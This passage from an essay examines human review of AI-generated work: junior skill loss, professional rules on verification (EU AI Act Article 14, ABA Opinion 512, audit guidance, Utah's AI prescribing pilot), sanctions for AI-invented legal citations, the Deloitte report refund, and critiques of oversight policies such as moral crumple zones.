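It is also unclear how much junior work is disappearing. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites studies that found falling employment or hiring among young workers in AI-exposed occupations in the United States and Sweden, and others that found no distinct fall in junior hiring. Even where firms hire as many juniors as before, their work may have changed, as it has for the junior lawyers at Quinn Emanuel who now check AI-drafted memos.

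AI might also speed up training. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) summarises a working paper by Christian Catalini, who warns that automating entry-level work threatens the supply of people able to check AI. But he also suggests that juniors could use AI as a "sandbox" to gain years of experience in months. His argument is economic, and the summary includes no measurement of this gain.

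Most proposed remedies give people back some of the old work. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She added that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. A firm with an excellent agent could therefore need to spend more on training its reviewers than a firm with a poor one.

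Law schools have begun to set limits on AI. The University of Texas changed its AI policy to prevent skill loss, according to Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026). Julian Nyarko of Stanford told Bloomberg Law that the randomised trials conflict. He contrasted the Minnesota result with a Cornell study in which students who used AI on one task did worse on later tasks and gave up sooner. Some AI products now have learning modes, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode.

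No one seems to have published a trial of a firm's programme of unaided work, or of a rule that juniors attempt a task before seeing the agent's version. The closest evidence comes from education. The AI version that withheld solutions protected students' exam results, and Lira and colleagues cite earlier research in which people learned more when they tried a problem before using AI rather than after. Answering first had mixed effects on the accuracy of reviewers' immediate decisions, but it may still be useful training because it gives juniors their own attempt to compare with the agent's.

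A firm that wants to know whether its juniors are learning has to test them without AI. In the logic-puzzle experiment, predictions based on people's earlier AI-assisted performance overestimated how well they would do alone. A manager who judges a junior analyst by the reports she produces with an agent could make the same mistake. Having the analyst find planted errors in reports without AI would be a better test.

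Reviewers can do occasional unaided work without using up most of the time that agents save. Suppose a junior analyst is responsible for ten market reports a year. Writing them all would take her 70 hours, at seven hours each, and reviewing the agent's versions would take 15. If she also writes one report from the raw files before she opens the agent's version, her total rises to 22 hours, and the firm still saves 48. A beginner would probably need more than seven hours for a report, and a senior colleague would have to go through the differences between the two versions with her, but the firm would also get an independent replication of one report in ten.

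## What do professional rules ask of the person who signs?

If an analyst signs the market report and the southern launch fails, the managers know whom to hold responsible. But her signature improves the report only if being accountable for it makes her check it more carefully and she has the time and skill to do so.

No professional rule governs the appliance maker's report, but lawyers, auditors and doctors work under such rules, and companies that use AI for certain sensitive decisions in the European Union soon will too. The table compares the main rules as of December 2026 and a pilot scheme in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments. None of them requires anyone to redo the AI's work.

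| Rule or scheme | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Law, but does not apply yet | Systems that people are able to validate and override |
| American Bar Association (ABA), Formal Opinion 512 | Ethics advice to lawyers | Validation, in an amount that depends on the tool and the task |
| Rule 11, US federal civil procedure | Binding | A responsible signer who has made a reasonable inquiry |
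| PCAOB auditing standards | Binding, with nothing specific to AI | A responsible partner and a review of the team's work, with partial redoing as one option |
| UK Financial Reporting Council (FRC), AI guidance | Guidance to audit firms | Validation, which can be lighter if the tool tests well |
| Utah's prescribing pilot | Running since October 2026 | Validation of every prescription at first, later of a sample |

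### Europe's rule on oversight

Article 14 covers systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that writes market reports or a law firm's drafting tool would normally fall outside it.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how much of the output the overseers must check.

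Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law. The provider has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness is a modest aim, since wrong recommendations in the ChatGPT-4o trial misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the uneven division of responsibility between providers and the organisations that use their systems. A provider can explain automation bias in a manual, but it doesn't decide how much time reviewers get for each case.

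The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Such a rule can easily fail in practice, as only 1% of the nurses' double checks described earlier were independent. EU or national law can also exempt police, border and asylum authorities, which are likely to be among the main users, if two checks are deemed disproportionate.

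None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier delayed it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page gives 2 August 2028.

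### How far a lawyer must verify

Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a document for a U.S. federal court already certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and believes the law supports her arguments.

The ABA applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion is advice, and each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer needs to verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses an AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read them all if she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

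The ABA expects more for court filings. The lawyer must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including a failure to mention controlling authority (law the court is bound to follow). She can notice a missing authority only if she already knows the law or searches for it herself, so this part of the opinion in effect requires her to redo some of the work.

The opinion also allows less verification when a lawyer's past experience with a tool gives her good reason to rely on it. An article in the National Law Review objects that this contradicts the ABA's description of these tools as rapidly changing, because experience with last week's version may not apply to today's. Lawyers also can't safely check less just because a product is made for lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated at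 rates of 17% to 33%. Current versions may well do better, but a federal appeals court dealt with errors from one such tool as recently as April 2026.

UNC Law Library also describes a new court rule that leaves less to the lawyer's judgment. It requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that they have cited them accurately, which means checking them against a source. If a court reads "accurately" loosely, a lawyer could comply with the rule and still cite a real case for a principle it doesn't support.

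### Sanctions for invented citations

Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI-invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Not all of these are sanctions, and many do not involve lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in an October version. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. Where the court ordered a payment, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000.

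Other penalties are more severe. In June 2026, a US appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. In November, Scottish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations* reported that the European Court of Human Rights had barred a lawyer for two years.

The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools rather than to more careful lawyers.

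Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But the database held only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures go by decision date, he added about 230 older cases during 2026, and the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. The database also leaves out invented citations that no court noticed.

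Courts punish lawyers for failing to check their work and for being dishonest about it afterwards. Vaquill quotes several judges who wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the problem promptly. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in a Delaware case found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over citations an AI had made up. Two had to pay $3,000. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, and the judge did not fine him. That result seems humane, but the case also shows that a lawyer can sign a brief he has had almost no time to check.

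### What audit regulators expect

Auditors have the most detailed rules on checking, but few of those rules mention AI. Under PCAOB standards in the United States, the partner in charge is responsible for the audit, and she or senior colleagues helping her must review the team's work. Auditors can choose recalculation and reperformance, among other procedures. The PCAOB has issued no standard or staff guidance specific to AI, according to Fieldguide, which sells audit software.

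PCAOB staff asked audit firms, mainly larger ones, about generative AI. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024), which is not a rule, reports that some firms said employees remain responsible for work they do with AI and supervisors should review it as diligently as any other work. The same diligence may not be enough, since a partner probably knows the usual mistakes of junior auditors much better than those of an AI.

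The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes four ways to reduce the risk of bad output: designing the system well, testing it before use, training staff, and having people review the output. Firms can rely less on one of these if they rely more on others. If a tool consistently does well in testing and staff know how to use it, a lighter review may be appropriate. If auditors write their own prompts, the firm's central tests reveal less about the results they will get, so the firm may need a more extensive review.

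This makes sense given the earlier finding that reviewers can make a strong AI's work worse, and it lets firms spend their reviewers' time where it is most useful. But the FRC leaves the amount of review to professional judgment and sets no minimum. It also warns that an auditor can misuse correct output. For example, a tool might find and summarise the leases in a set of contracts, and an auditor might mistake this for a summary of the whole contracts and miss other obligations. Checking the summary against the leases wouldn't reveal that mistake.

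In the UK, the partner in charge signs a company's audit report in her own name. She usually has a say in how many hours the team spends on the audit, whereas the Delaware lawyer had no say in how long his colleagues spent on their brief.

### Utah's disappearing doctor

In most medical uses of AI, a clinician approves each decision. Utah is testing how soon that approval can stop, in a pilot that began on 5 October 2026 and lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions after the prescriptions are issued. After that, they check a weekly sample.

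All three stages are validation, but they protect patients differently. In the first, a physician can stop a bad prescription. In the second, she may discover it only after the patient has started the treatment. In the third, most prescriptions never reach a physician. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so most errors should do limited harm.

The scheme makes the purpose of review clearer than a rule that requires a doctor's approval forever, because it uses review to find out whether the AI is reliable. However, 100 patients are too few to reveal rare problems. Even if physicians found no serious errors among them, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 3%, or higher if the physicians missed any.

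### The report that Deloitte partly refunded

In 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered an assurance review of an automated system that penalises people on welfare benefits when they miss obligations such as appointments. The Australian government paid about A$440,000 for the report.

Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field, and the book turned out not to exist. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Rudge had found up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte published a corrected version and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It disclosed in the new version that it had used GPT-4o for part of the work, but did not say that the AI had caused the errors.

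Ars Technica counted 141 entries in the original reference list. At a minute each, someone could have looked up every one in less than two and a half hours and caught the invented sources. It isn't publicly known who at Deloitte reviewed the report or what they checked, but either nobody did this or nobody acted on the result. The department that received the report didn't catch the errors before publishing it, either. Perhaps Deloitte and the department each relied on the other, as the less experienced nurses seem to have done when they checked in pairs.

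The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true, since a conclusion can be sound even if a footnote supporting it is wrong. But Rudge pointed out that the new version often replaced one invented source with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular evidence. If he is right, checking the references would have prevented the embarrassment but not improved the analysis.

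Deloitte's name on the cover didn't ensure that the report was properly checked, but it meant the government could demand money from the firm. An anonymous author would have paid nothing for the same errors.

### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that responsibility often falls on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, Elish writes, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, the operators made mistakes, but they also had to make sense of a confusing system that other people had designed.

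The reviewer from an earlier section could end up in this position. She had time to properly check only 23 of the 70 reports the agents delivered each week. If her firm has her sign all 70 and one proves disastrous, that report will carry her signature but not the name of the manager who set her workload.

Ben Green (2022) makes a related criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found two problems. First, research suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies require. The detection rates described earlier also suggest this, though they vary widely. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a human seems to be in control. Green therefore thinks such a policy can be worse than having none.

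A defender of named responsibility can reply that even fewer people would check without it. In Huang and colleagues' model, making a worker answerable narrows the gap between what a correct result is worth to her and what it is worth to her employer. If the firm is liable too, it has a reason to pay for her time, for better tools, and for a second reader when the stakes are high. The ABA's opinion follows this logic in requiring law firm managers to set clear policies on AI.

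The reply is convincing only if the penalty is large enough and falls on someone who can change how the work is done. Suppose that checking every citation in a brief costs $200 of a lawyer's time. If the only risk were a $3,000 fine, the check would pay for itself only if it prevented a fine in at least one brief out of 15. A suspension or the loss of a major client could cost far more, so the check could be worthwhile even if it prevented one much less often. But even a severe penalty doesn't help a reviewer who has 30 minutes to do 90 minutes of work. It is more likely to make her refuse to sign or leave the job.

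Elish's criticism therefore applies most strongly to junior reviewers and to people like the Delaware local counsel. It applies less to an audit partner who can delay her signature until the team has done more work. A firm that takes the reply seriously would also require a signature from the person who sets the reviewers' workload.

### Does any rule require proof that review works?

None of these rules requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Several encourage testing the AI. A lawyer can try a tool on a sample of contracts, and the FRC describes how audit firms test their tools before use. These tests show how often the tool is wrong, but not whether a reviewer would notice its errors.

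Article 14's wording comes closest, because it requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have had training. But finding out whether staff would press the button at the right moment requires an experiment with real users, which takes much longer and may need repeating when the system changes.

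American audit firms will have to follow the PCAOB's new quality control standard, QC 1000, from 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*). As adopted in 2024, the standard requires firms to evaluate their quality control system every year and report the result to the PCAOB. A firm could use that evaluation to measure how well its staff review AI output, but the standard doesn't specifically require this.

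Inspectors also re-examine some of auditors' finished work, and opposing lawyers have good reason to check each other's citations. Both sometimes find errors that a reviewer missed. Utah's physicians have no obvious equivalent, since a patient prescribed the wrong acne cream may stop using it without telling anyone.

Under Green's proposal, a government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then have a chance to review that case before the agency could go ahead. For an AI that drafts decisions on benefits, the agency might have to give its caseworkers drafts with known errors and publish how many errors they caught.
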